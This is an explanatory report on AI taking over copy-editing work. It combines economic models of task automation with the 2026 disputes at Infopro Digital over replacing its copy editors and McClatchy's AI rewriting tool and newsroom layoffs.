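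| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

On average, the three models lost a quarter of the content. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than many small ones, and nothing in the output pointed to them. The models did better on computer code than on ordinary language. Basic tools for reading and writing files did not help, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with them, ending at 68.3%.

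Splitting and merging ledgers is much harder than correcting a news story, and a story rarely goes through 20 edits, so the figures after two edits are more relevant to a newsroom. Even then, a loss of 3% to 6% is far more than any copy desk would accept. Newer models probably lose less. But when one agent writes a story, another shortens it and a third adapts it for a newsletter, each works from the previous agent's output, so mistakes carry over. Agents that return only a list of corrections avoid much of this.

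### What editing is worth to readers

There is some evidence that readers care about editing. In an experiment published in 2015, Fred Vultee, a journalism professor at Wayne State University, had people read edited and unedited news articles. They rated the edited ones higher for professionalism, organisation, writing and value. Because the experiment compared human editing with no editing, it supports editing in general but does not show that human editors are better than machines. A model that corrects the spelling and tightens the sentences might well earn the same higher ratings.

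Readers can also rate only what they can see. They may mark a story down for the misspelling "comittee", but they can't mark it down for giving the wrong day for a meeting unless they were there. GDPval's graders are better placed because they know the field and have the reference files, but they too judge the finished product and can't see what happens after publication.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the people who wrote without it did, but were about as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among the heavy users. The writers were judging their own work, but the results suggest that satisfaction surveys of columnists or readers could miss changes that a good copy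 editor would refuse to make.

None of these studies gave a copy editor and an AI system the same news stories. A fair test would compare three versions of each story: as the reporter filed it, edited by a specialist, and edited by an agent with the newsroom's style guide and search tools. Readers could rate all three, but someone with the reporter's notes and source documents, such as council minutes, would have to count the errors each editor removed, missed and introduced.

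## What does economics predict when part of an editor's job is automated?

When a publisher gives some of an editor's tasks to an AI system and keeps people for the rest, economists predict that the number of editors and their pay can each rise or fall. The outcome depends mainly on which tasks the AI takes over and how much more the publisher can sell once editing costs less.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

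Much of the current work starts from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model, which Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*. In this model, making a product requires a range of tasks, and a firm assigns each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines become cheaper for a task, workers lose the task and its income (the displacement effect). Automation also makes the product cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more labour for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Over time, firms also create new tasks for people, which restore some of the lost income.

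The three effects add up in a simple equation:

total pay = value of output × workers' share of that value

Higher productivity raises the value of output. Workers' share of that value falls when software takes over their tasks (displacement) and rises when they take on new ones. Suppose an editing agency sells £1 million of work a year and pays 60% of that, £600,000, to its editors. If software takes over some of their tasks and their share falls to 40%, their total pay drops to £400,000 unless the agency sells more. Sales would have to reach £1.5 million to bring their pay back to £600,000. If the editors also take on a new task, such as maintaining the style instructions that the software follows, and their share recovers to 45%, sales of about £1.33 million are enough.

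Economists call a technology "so-so" if it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. It displaces as many people as a much cheaper one would, but it saves too little to bring in much new business. An AI editor would be so-so if someone had to carefully check every change it made.

New tasks may not help the people who lost the old ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT note that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as a job before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. But they also note that new expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete. A publisher that needs someone to look after its editing agents may well hire a programmer rather than one of its former editors.

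### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In the task model, automating any task reduces the demand for labour. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that how hard the task was compared with the rest of the job also matters.

Computers took over routine work in two American occupations, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers did the basic bookkeeping for accounting clerks and left them the problems that need training. For inventory clerks, computers took over record-keeping and pricing, which had needed the most training, and left counting and stocking, which almost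 anyone can do.

Two assumptions produce this pattern in Autor and Thompson's model. A worker can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it, so an air traffic controller could work as a crossing guard, but not the reverse. And everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines do not do. If a machine takes the hardest tasks, people who could not do the job before can now enter it, and their competition pushes pay down. If it takes the easy ones, newcomers still need the full expertise, and those who have it can spend all their time using it. A lecture by Autor and Thompson (2024), *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, sets out what to expect in an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

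| | A machine takes the hard tasks | A machine takes the easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | rises | rises |
| Expertise needed for the work left | falls | rises |
| Employment | rises | holds steady or falls |
| Pay | holds steady or falls | rises |

To test this, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of how much expertise a task takes, and they found one in the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists have their own words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a description full of rare words probably describes an expert task. For each word they took a standard index of how common it is in American school and college texts:

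index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is the word's frequency per million words, with less weight for words that appear in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Subtracting the index from 100 gives a number that rises with expertise. A task's score is the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

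The measure makes some odd mistakes. "Mop" counts as a fairly expert word because it is rare in print, and a physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials scores low because its words are ordinary. Autor and Thompson corrected for part of this with a list of words that most fourth-grade pupils know. The corrected measure alone still accounts for about a third of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

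They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, which together cover almost all American civilian jobs. Software matched tasks by meaning, so a task counted as removed or added only if the other year's description had nothing similar. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation (the typical distance of an occupation from the average), its pay rose by about 18%. When the score rose by a tenth of that amount, employment fell by about 5%. Removing easy tasks from a job therefore tended to raise pay and cut employment, and removing hard tasks tended to do the reverse.

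The number of tasks mattered too, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model implies. With expertise held constant, an occupation that gained 10% more tasks had about 14% more employment and 3% higher pay.

The pay result is firmer than the employment result. It held up in a stricter test, which used the routine work each occupation contained in 1977 to predict its change in expertise. In the same test, the employment result became statistically significant only when Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They left these out because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks machines can't do. But an editor would worry most about an occupation losing nearly all its tasks to machines.

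### Proofreaders

Proofreaders are one of Autor and Thompson's main examples, and the closest to copy editors. Lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), also titled *Expertise*, show that the number of American proofreaders fell by 60% between 1980 and 2018, while employment in other occupations rose by 49%. Over the same period, proofreaders' hourly wages rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. Most of the job losses came after 2000, when the number of proofreaders was still only 17% below its 1980 level.

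In 1977 the official description of a proofreader's job included placing the proof and the original copy side by side on a reading board. By 2018 that task had gone, and the description included consulting reference books on grammar and composition. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports a talk in which Autor described proofreading as having moved from checking spelling to helping people with their writing. That stretches the meaning of proofreading, because in publishing copy editors and developmental editors do that work.

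Proofreaders' average pay rose 44% between 1980 and 2018, but their number fell 60%. Total pay for the occupation therefore fell by about 42% (0.40 × 1.44 = 0.58), if average hours stayed the same. Higher average pay also doesn't mean that any individual proofreader got a raise, because the average goes up when the lowest-paid people leave. Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate this effect from actual raises in their data.

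They also acknowledge that employment may instead fall because faster workers meet the demand for their work, so employers need fewer of them however many people qualify. For proofreaders this seems more likely than a shortage of qualified people, because American newspapers were cutting skilled copy editors during the 2000s.

### Which kind of task does generative AI take from editors?

Autor and Thompson remark in *Beyond Job Displacement* that proofreading is an expert task for editorial assistants and an inexpert one for professors. A professor whose software proofreads her articles has more time for research, which is what the university pays her for. An editorial assistant with the same software loses one of the more skilled parts of the job. More people can do the remaining work, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning the assistant's pay will fall.

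AI probably takes the easy tasks from copy editors. Today's agents can handle spelling, house style and cutting to length, but are often unreliable on facts and legal risk. An editor who no longer corrects punctuation could spend more time on problems such as a hint that a councillor took money. Copy editors would then have fewer jobs but better pay, as happened with proofreaders. Lichtinger makes a similar point about seniority in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. Junior staff tend to do more routine, text-based work, which is more exposed to AI, while senior staff advise clients and decide strategy.

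The opposite case is that language is the copy editor's hard task. Most adults can make a phone call or compare two dates, but turning a muddled paragraph into a clear one without changing its meaning takes years of practice. Older software could only follow written rules, so it caught misspellings but not muddled paragraphs. Autor and Thompson think AI is very different from earlier machines because it learns from examples and can pick up skills that people have but cannot put into rules. If AI takes over the rewriting, a reporter or a junior web producer may be able to do the rest of the copy editor's job. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes this as a race. AI raises what each worker produces, which pushes pay up, but it lowers the expertise that newcomers need, which pushes pay down.

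Studies of other jobs differ on whether AI helps less skilled or more skilled workers most. In an article for the IMF (2025), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb discuss a study of call-centre staff who received an AI assistant. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novices and low-skilled workers, but hardly at all among the most experienced. Among scientists, AI helped the more skilled most. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb attribute the difference to judgment, which matters more in a scientist's work. Lichtinger cautions against drawing strong conclusions from experiments that give juniors and seniors the same task, because in real firms they do different ones.

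The effect on copy editors depends largely on how carefully publishers want the AI's edits reviewed. Noticing that an AI has changed "may pay up to £2 million" to "will pay £2 million" takes about as much skill as editing the sentence in the first place. A publisher that insists on such care will need experts, whose pay should hold up, but many more people can do the job if a quick read before approval is enough. Autor and Thompson's framework takes the content of the remaining tasks as given, whereas here the employer partly decides it. Their data also end in 2018, and Autor himself treats the effect of AI as an open question.

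### Ten editors and 400 hours

Autor and Thompson predict that employment rises when machines take the hard tasks. The prediction depends on their assumption that when an occupation's work becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. That is a strong assumption for editors inside a publishing company, as a made-up example shows.

Ten editors each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. They spend 240 of these hours correcting texts and 160 on everything else. An AI system takes over the correction, but people need 60 hours to review its work. The same number of articles now takes 160 + 60 = 220 hours, the work of 5.5 editors. To keep all ten busy, the publisher would have to publish 82% more articles (400 ÷ 220 ≈ 1.82).

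Whether the publisher can sell that many depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Assume that the editors' wages stay the same, the AI costs nothing, the publisher passes the whole saving on to its customers, and each article gets the same editing as before.

If editing is the entire cost of the product, as it nearly is for a freelance editor or an editing agency, the price falls by 45%. An elasticity of 1 is then enough to save all ten posts, because customers spend the same amount as before and, at 55% of the old price, buy 82% more.

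But an article also needs a reporter, photographs, a website and someone to sell advertisements. If editing makes up 15% of its cost, a 45% saving on editing lowers the total by only 6.75%. The elasticity needed to keep ten editors is

ln(1.82) / −ln(1 − 0.0675) ≈ 8.6

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same formula gives the figures for other shares:

| Editing as a share of the product's cost | Fall in the product's price | Elasticity needed to keep ten editors |
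|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 1 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 2.3 |
| 15% | 6.75% | 8.6 |
| 5% | 2.25% | 26 |

An elasticity of 8.6 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by almost 9%, far more than it would for most products. With a more ordinary elasticity of 2, the publisher in the 15% case would sell 15% more articles and need 6.3 editors. Many articles also have no price to cut. A free site funded by advertising would have to find readers for 82% more articles, and readers have limited time.

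Changing the financial assumptions mostly makes things worse for the editors. If the AI costs as much as one editor's salary, the required elasticity in the 15% case rises from 8.6 to about 11. The price also falls less if the remaining editors get a rise, as proofreaders apparently did. If the publisher keeps the savings as profit, the price and sales stay the same, which leaves work for 5.5 editors. With 120 hours of review instead of 60, the publisher would need seven editors, and with 240 hours the AI would save no labour.

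If the publisher can edit each article more than before, it could keep all ten editors, publish the same number of articles, and use the 180 hours saved to check more facts. It would save nothing on wages, so it would have to believe the extra checking was worth 4.5 salaries.

### When the tasks left over hold back the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models when extra work on the tasks that aren't automated is worthwhile. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

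Suppose an editor scores 0.95 for correcting a story's text, 0.80 for checking its facts and 0.90 for legal checks, and the story's quality is the product of these scores, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68. If an AI corrects the text equally well and the editor uses the time saved to raise the score for facts to 0.95, quality rises to 0.81. But if the AI scores only 0.70 for correction, quality falls to 0.60, even with the editor's better fact-checking.

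Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions from their model. First, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the example, the editor now has more time to check facts, so an AI fact-checker has to be better than before to be worth using. Second, firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. A publisher could leave its copy desk alone for years and then replace much of it within months. Third, workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because each hour they spend on the bottlenecks, the tasks that hold back production, supports more output. Exposure scores that average over tasks will therefore overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on each other in this way.

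The editor-in-chief of *Journal Métro*, who verifies every AI draft himself, is a bottleneck of this kind. Each hour he spends checking now results in more published stories than it would if reporters had to write each one from scratch. Whether he earns more as a result depends partly on how many other people could do the checking.

The theory also depends on customers noticing quality. Readers can rarely spot a factual error, so a publisher may gain little from better fact-checking and prefer to save the salaries. The theory is strongest for legal risk, where one bad sentence can cost a newspaper more than an editor earns in a year.

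It also works only as long as some task is left for people. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job stays with a human as long as machines cannot do at least one of its core tasks. As automation approaches completion, the number of these jobs and the total income from labour shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not fall. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) presents another task model, in which the role of labour in production collapses once automation is complete. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay in an occupation keeps rising as machines take over harder and harder tasks, then drops suddenly when they take the last one that needs expertise. High pay among the last copy editors would therefore not show that their jobs are safe.

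A publisher can also remove a bottleneck by dropping the task, even if no machine can do it well. Redazione Zero and the American town papers without a local editor have dropped human approval, and their owners have accepted the risk of more mistakes.

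## What happened when Infopro Digital tried to replace its copy editors?

On 4 May 2026 Infopro Digital, the largest trade publisher in France, announced that it would cut all 19 of its permanent copy-editing jobs and give the work to an AI tool. This is the clearest known case of a publisher trying to replace a whole group of specialist editors with AI. The 26 affected titles include L'Usine nouvelle (manufacturing), LSA (retail), and Le Moniteur (construction). In September a court suspended eight of the cuts and told the company to test the tool under real conditions.

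### Two years of disputes before the plan

Infopro Digital was leaving jobs empty before it planned to replace anyone with software. By September 2024 it had not filled at least 16 journalists' posts vacated since January, according to *Infopro Digital : Non aux gels de remplacements !* (2024), a statement by elected staff representatives published by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT. In October, 248 journalists, including some freelancers, were eligible to vote on the hiring freeze. Turnout was 73.8%, and the newsrooms rejected the freeze, according to another union, the SNJ (2024).

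The company was also introducing generative AI tools, which at first could improve the style of an article, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts, according to *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. French employers have to consult works councils, which are elected by staff, on new technology that affects working conditions. The councils at two subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, asked for a consultation. Management refused, telling them that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

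On 15 July 2025 a court in Créteil, near Paris, sided with the councils. It ordered the company to switch off its generative AI tools until the consultation was over, or pay €1,000 for each day it did not. Each council also received €5,000 in damages, according to SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*.

The consultation changed little. Staff representatives complained that management had switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and not until late August. The councils' consultants reported that staff lacked training and that management had no view of how AI would affect their jobs. Both councils then gave unfavourable opinions, which are only advisory. Management promised training, declined to negotiate a charter on the use of AI, and restored access to the two tools, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence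 artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). Management announced the job cuts five months later.

### Nineteen posts become five

The plan covered only permanent staff and did not mention copy editors on fixed-term contracts. Five new "edition heads" (*chefs d'édition*) would work with the AI across the 26 titles. *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026) reports that the company offered other work to 12 of the 19 copy editors. Five of the offers were for the edition head posts, and the other seven were for jobs as writers, picture editors, a video journalist and a head of layout. The remaining seven copy editors received no offer.

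Under the old arrangement there were between one and two titles per copy editor, while each edition head would have had about five. In the previous section's ten-editor example, AI took over 60% of the editors' hours, and reviewing its output added back 15% of the original hours. With the same proportions, Infopro Digital would still have needed ten or eleven of its 19 copy editors. For five people to be enough, with review taking just as long, the tool would have had to take over nearly 90% of the hours.

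Picture editors and a head of layout would presumably take on some of the copy editors' page work, and reporters could edit more of their own copy. Somebody had to work out how much extra work each of them would get, and this became the main issue in the dispute.

### What the tool did

Staff representatives first saw the tool demonstrated after the company had opened the formal redundancy procedure. Jérôme Ribault, a delegate of the union FO, attended and told Bouvines that someone put a raw article into the system, which corrected typography and spelling, proposed a rewrite and checked the facts.

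Ribault said the tool's fact-checking only highlighted facts, including old ones. Its rewrite made the article longer, although copy editors mostly have to shorten articles. Ribault does not mention headlines, captions or legal risk, so the tool may have left these to people.

Ribault was fighting the plan and saw unfinished software, so his account may be harsher than a neutral observer's. But the weaknesses he described are plausible because other AI editing systems share them. Monnier (2026), in *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction*, calls the tool an AI agent, but nothing in Ribault's description suggests that it chose its own steps, so it was probably closer to a fixed chain of requests.

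Management said that its tests had been "very conclusive". According to Ribault, a small team with no journalists had run them on several dozen articles. Such tests can show whether a tool corrects spelling, but testers who aren't journalists may not notice that a rewrite has weakened a claim or dropped a condition, and testing individual articles doesn't show how long it takes to produce a whole magazine. Staff representatives asked to see a magazine that the tool had checked without human help. Management could not show them one, but planned a dummy issue, a complete trial magazine, for June.

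### Management's reasons and the staff's objections

Management's reasons have reached the public mostly through its opponents, who quote or paraphrase them. SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026), which the staff representatives wrote the day after the announcement, gives the fullest version. Managers cited a "technological change", falling print runs, the general difficulties of the press, and a plan to concentrate on the online titles. They said AI would maintain the quality of the content.

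These reasons are stronger than the staff's account suggests. A publisher with a shrinking print business has good reason to reorganise before it starts losing money. Infopro Digital's copy editors also seem to have worked mostly on print, since staff complained that management refused to have online articles professionally edited. If readers were moving online, the company was paying copy editors to work on the declining part of its business.

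Falling print runs are a weaker argument than falling page counts, because a magazine needs the same editing whether it prints 10,000 copies or 50,000. Smaller runs reduce the income that pays for editing, but not the work. The staff representatives said that management had kept cutting pages as well as staff, and that these cuts had weakened the magazines. They also said that management had for years blocked copy editors from moving to online work. The company had listed copy editing among its "jobs at risk" and announced help with retraining, which the representatives said it never delivered.

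The staff's other main objection was that the company could afford its copy editors. In 2024 its subsidiaries Gisi and Groupe Moniteur together earned €38.4 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on sales of €141.6 million, a margin of 27.1%. A company with large debts could keep much less than that, but the figures still make it hard to argue that the two subsidiaries were in financial trouble.

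Technological change offered a way round this problem, because French law accepts it as a ground for economic dismissal, separate from financial difficulties. But management had spent months denying that generative AI was a new technology, and the staff representatives quickly pointed out the contradiction.

Ribault told Bouvines that the newsrooms did not oppose AI in principle but wanted a charter, negotiated with staff representatives, to govern its use. He feared that subscribers, who are demanding and pay high prices, would get worse articles if an unreliable tool replaced the copy editors.

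### A strike, an appeal ruling and missing figures

Staff went on strike on 6 and 7 May and passed a motion of no confidence in management. On 18 June more than 1,000 media workers demonstrated in Paris against cuts and takeovers at several companies. The organisers named Infopro Digital as one of those companies, according to SNJ-CGT's *Après la manifestation historique du 18 juin, le combat continue !* (2026).

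On 21 May, between the strike and the march, the Paris court of appeal ruled that the company had to consult its works councils on AI. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the court suspended the tools in question until the consultation was complete. The ruling almost certainly concerned the earlier tools, on which the councils had given their opinions in December, because the case number dates from 2025. Bouvines, however, presents it as a ruling on the AI that was to replace the copy editors. The ruling did not stop the job cuts, but it confirmed that generative AI counted as a new technology at Infopro Digital. Management had by then conceded this in effect by citing technological change as a reason for the dismissals.

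The councils had until 15 July to give their opinion on the redundancy plan. At Groupe Moniteur, the experts they had appointed could not finish their reports because management had not handed over the documents they requested. SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026) lists what was still missing after nine weeks of requests, including usable clocking-in data, which would show how much overtime people already worked, and a description of who read each article before the reorganisation and who would read it afterwards. The experts also wanted to know how the company had estimated the workload of Moniteur's three new edition heads, and how much money the job cuts themselves would save.

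On 7 July the regional labour authority asked the company for the same information, including the reading arrangements before and after the change. It strongly urged management to extend the procedure by at least a month, not counting the August holidays. Three days later management postponed the council meeting planned for 15 July. Two months after announcing that software would take over the work, the company had still not given its staff a usable account of who would check what.

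### The court suspends the plan at Gisi

Gisi, which publishes L'Usine nouvelle and LSA, was to lose eight of the 19 copy editors. In July its works council asked the Créteil court for an urgent order. *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA* (Paquette, 2026) gives the main arguments.

The council said the company had never measured the copy editors' existing workload or worked out who would take over which tasks. It said the company also hadn't run a realistic simulation of the tool's new functions or looked at each title separately, although the magazines and their newsrooms differ. Management had acknowledged that people would have to check the work the AI did in the copy editors' place, so the council argued that management couldn't deny the plan would create extra work. An expert report warned of overwork, poorer-quality work, less autonomy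 and a loss of meaning in the job.

On 15 September the judge found a manifestly unlawful disturbance, which allows a French court to intervene urgently, and suspended the reorganisation and the eight dismissals. The company had to test the tool under real conditions and produce dummy issues. These had to confirm its estimates of what share of the copy editors' tasks the tool could do and which tasks it could not take over. The dummy issue planned for June either never appeared or did not satisfy the judge.

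The order set a penalty of €8,000 for each day of delay, eight times the 2025 rate, for up to three months. The maximum would be about €730,000, or roughly 2% of the two subsidiaries' 2024 earnings. The judge refused the council's request for damages.

The judge decided the case on health and safety grounds, because a company can't protect its staff from overwork if it doesn't know how much work its plan will create. The ruling does not forbid publishers from replacing copy editors with AI. If the tests show that the tool does most of the job and that the remaining staff can manage the rest, Gisi will have a much better case for going ahead. The tests could also show that five edition heads are too few. An economist would want the same figures the judge asked for before predicting how many editors a publisher needs.

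The Fédération européenne des journalistes (2026), in *France*, called the order the first legal battle won in France at a time when AI threatens journalists' jobs. On 12 October Monnier reported that the courts had sided with the staff "for now". No appeal or test results seem to have become public by early December.

The order applies only to Gisi. The other 11 posts must belong to Groupe Moniteur, whose redundancy plan was awaiting official approval in mid-September. Paquette expected the ruling to affect that plan, since both companies planned the same approach. It has not been reported whether the authorities approved the plan, so some of those 11 copy editors may already have lost their jobs.

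### Was AI the reason for the cuts?

Unlike the editors who closed The New York Times's copy desk in 2017, Infopro Digital's managers said that software could do the work. Their statement is direct evidence of AI's role, but the company had a legal reason to make it. Because its margin was 27%, the company could defend dismissals more easily by citing technological change than financial difficulties. The experts' requests also show that management had set a target for cutting the print division's operating costs. The company may have used AI to reach a target it would have pursued anyway.

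Staff numbers were falling long before the tool existed. Ribault told Bouvines that they had gone from 500 to under 300 in 13 years, presumably counting only the magazine business. That is a fall of about 4% a year, which would remove less than one post a year from a group of 19 copy editors. Abolishing all 19 at once is a sharp break from the trend and hard to explain unless managers believed that software could take over most of the work. AI, or at least their confidence in it, probably determined which jobs they chose and how fast they wanted to cut them.

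Their confidence is weak evidence of the tool's quality. Even the court's tests would measure only one product in one company, and a publisher with a better system might get a different result. The name of the model behind Infopro Digital's tool is not public, which makes the tool even harder to compare with the systems that researchers have tested.

The case also came to light under unusual conditions, because staff had elected councils that could hire experts and go to court, and unions that published each step. Even in France such a challenge can fail, depending on the tool. In February 2026 a Paris court held that an employer did not have to consult its works council about Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*. A publisher that replaces its copy editors gradually may never have to announce a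 plan. It can leave posts empty when editors leave, as Infopro Digital did with 16 journalists' posts in 2024, and give the work to software.

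## How much of the job cutting at other publishers is due to AI?

Infopro Digital's managers said that software would do the work of the copy editors they wanted to dismiss. Other publishers cut far more jobs in 2026, and most of them gave financial reasons. An employer's stated reason is weak evidence either way, so it also helps to check whether the publisher used an AI tool before the cuts, whether the tool did the tasks of the people who left, and what happened to the publisher's output afterwards. If software replaced people, most of their work should still appear in some form, but if it stopped appearing, the publisher dropped the work rather than automating it.

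### McClatchy's content scaling agent

The most evidence comes from McClatchy, an American chain that publishes 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald. The investment firm Chatham Asset Management bought it in 2020, after a bankruptcy. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes two early attempts at automation at the Herald. In 2021 the paper added a bot to its real estate team, and in 2025 it hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee machine-written material. By July 2026, according to an employee, that reporter was simply reporting on real estate.

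The content scaling agent is a bigger project. McClatchy began introducing it in March 2026, after years of publishing AI-generated summaries, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how it works. A journalist enters the web address of one or more published McClatchy stories, picks up to five target audiences, and sets a length of 200 to 1,500 words. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, rewrites the stories in the newsroom's house style. It can also produce a bullet-point summary, a video script, or a 400-to-800-word explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April, the Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves, and eight days later it published a 212-word bullet-point version.

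Under the tool's instructions, a person must review everything before publication. A person also chooses the story, the audience and the format, so the tool seems closer to a fixed chain of requests than to an agent in the stricter sense. It does some of an editor's tasks, such as cutting to length and applying house style, but it can only work on a story that somebody has already reported.

Executives wanted the tool to get more out of each story. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," said Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, at a staff meeting in March. Inventory here means pages to sell advertising on. In April the tool wrote four of the company's five most successful articles, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, which draws on reporting by Mark Keierleber.

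Some of these articles were of little use to readers. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum under renovation would not reopen until the following year. The tool turned this into a piece for people looking for something to do on Memorial Day weekend, telling them that the museum was still shut. Several journalists told Keierleber that checking and correcting the tool's output was extra work. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, reported that union members had also found errors in many of the AI-generated lists on McClatchy's sites in Washington state. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston.

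At this stage McClatchy was not using AI to shrink its reporting staff. At a meeting in late spring, it said it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier. But its finances were already poor, with revenue down $34 million in a year.

### Who lost their jobs in September

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) lists many of the jobs. The union's share of unionised workers laid off is 40% in that title, but about 30% in a report by the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency (Noveck, 2026, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*). The count of more than 90 understates the number of people affected, because it leaves out editors and any cuts at the 13 papers without a union.

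The jobs on the union's list belonged mostly to reporters and photographers. The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters, and the Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters. The Idaho Statesman laid off 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, which left a staff of nine. In Miami, the Herald lost its city hall reporter, and El Nuevo Herald, its Spanish-language sister paper, lost all its writers.

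An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that McClatchy's layoffs were not about AI. In a memo quoted by Noveck, Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, told staff that the company had deliberately maintained its investment in local reporters for five years, but that subscribers' interest did not justify it. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that management also cited an internal analysis in which consumer revenue had fallen 41% while spending on local news stayed flat. Local news spending per dollar of consumer revenue therefore rose by about 70% (1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.7).

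McClatchy had a reason to avoid mentioning AI. In July, staff at its papers in Washington and Idaho had ratified a union contract that bars the company from replacing them with AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. Infopro Digital had a reason to cite AI, because French law accepts technological change as a ground for dismissal. McClatchy told the Idaho union that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages, but it may still have had a financial motive. An American employer that says it cannot afford wages may have to show the union its finances, and a company that can afford its reporters can still decide that they bring in too little money.

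The tasks of the people who left are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that AI was not the cause. The content scaling agent cannot photograph a fire or persuade a source to talk. It also rewrites what reporters produce, so each dismissed reporter leaves it with less material. But an audience team gets stories to readers, usually by adapting them for search engines, newsletters and social media, and the tool does much of that adapting. It also writes video scripts. The Herald laid off its whole audience team and its only video producer. If AI displaced anyone at McClatchy in September, it was probably these people, but no public evidence shows that the tool took over their work.

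Coverage disappeared along with the reporters. Tacoma no longer has a McClatchy journalist dedicated to city hall, the county government or the schools. Software could have saved a little of this coverage, since Tucson Daily Brief already reports on town meetings from machine transcripts. McClatchy does not seem to have tried anything similar before it dropped these beats.

### Project Catalyst and the new websites

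Two months later, on 6 November, McClatchy executives presented a plan called Project Catalyst at a virtual staff meeting. Keierleber (2026) obtained the audio for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said the company would build AI agents into daily work and automate "non-core as well as core functions". He also said the plan could provide cash to keep the business afloat. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, told staff that debt payments used up much of the company's profits.

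The plan centres on four new websites, covering crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports. The sites publish AI-generated articles and sponsored content. Trend Hunter, which McClatchy bought in 2024, helps run them. The company uses AI to spot consumer trends and also sells goods. Kristine Sherred, a food reporter in Tacoma who chairs the Washington union, said staff left the meeting thinking it "wasn't about news".

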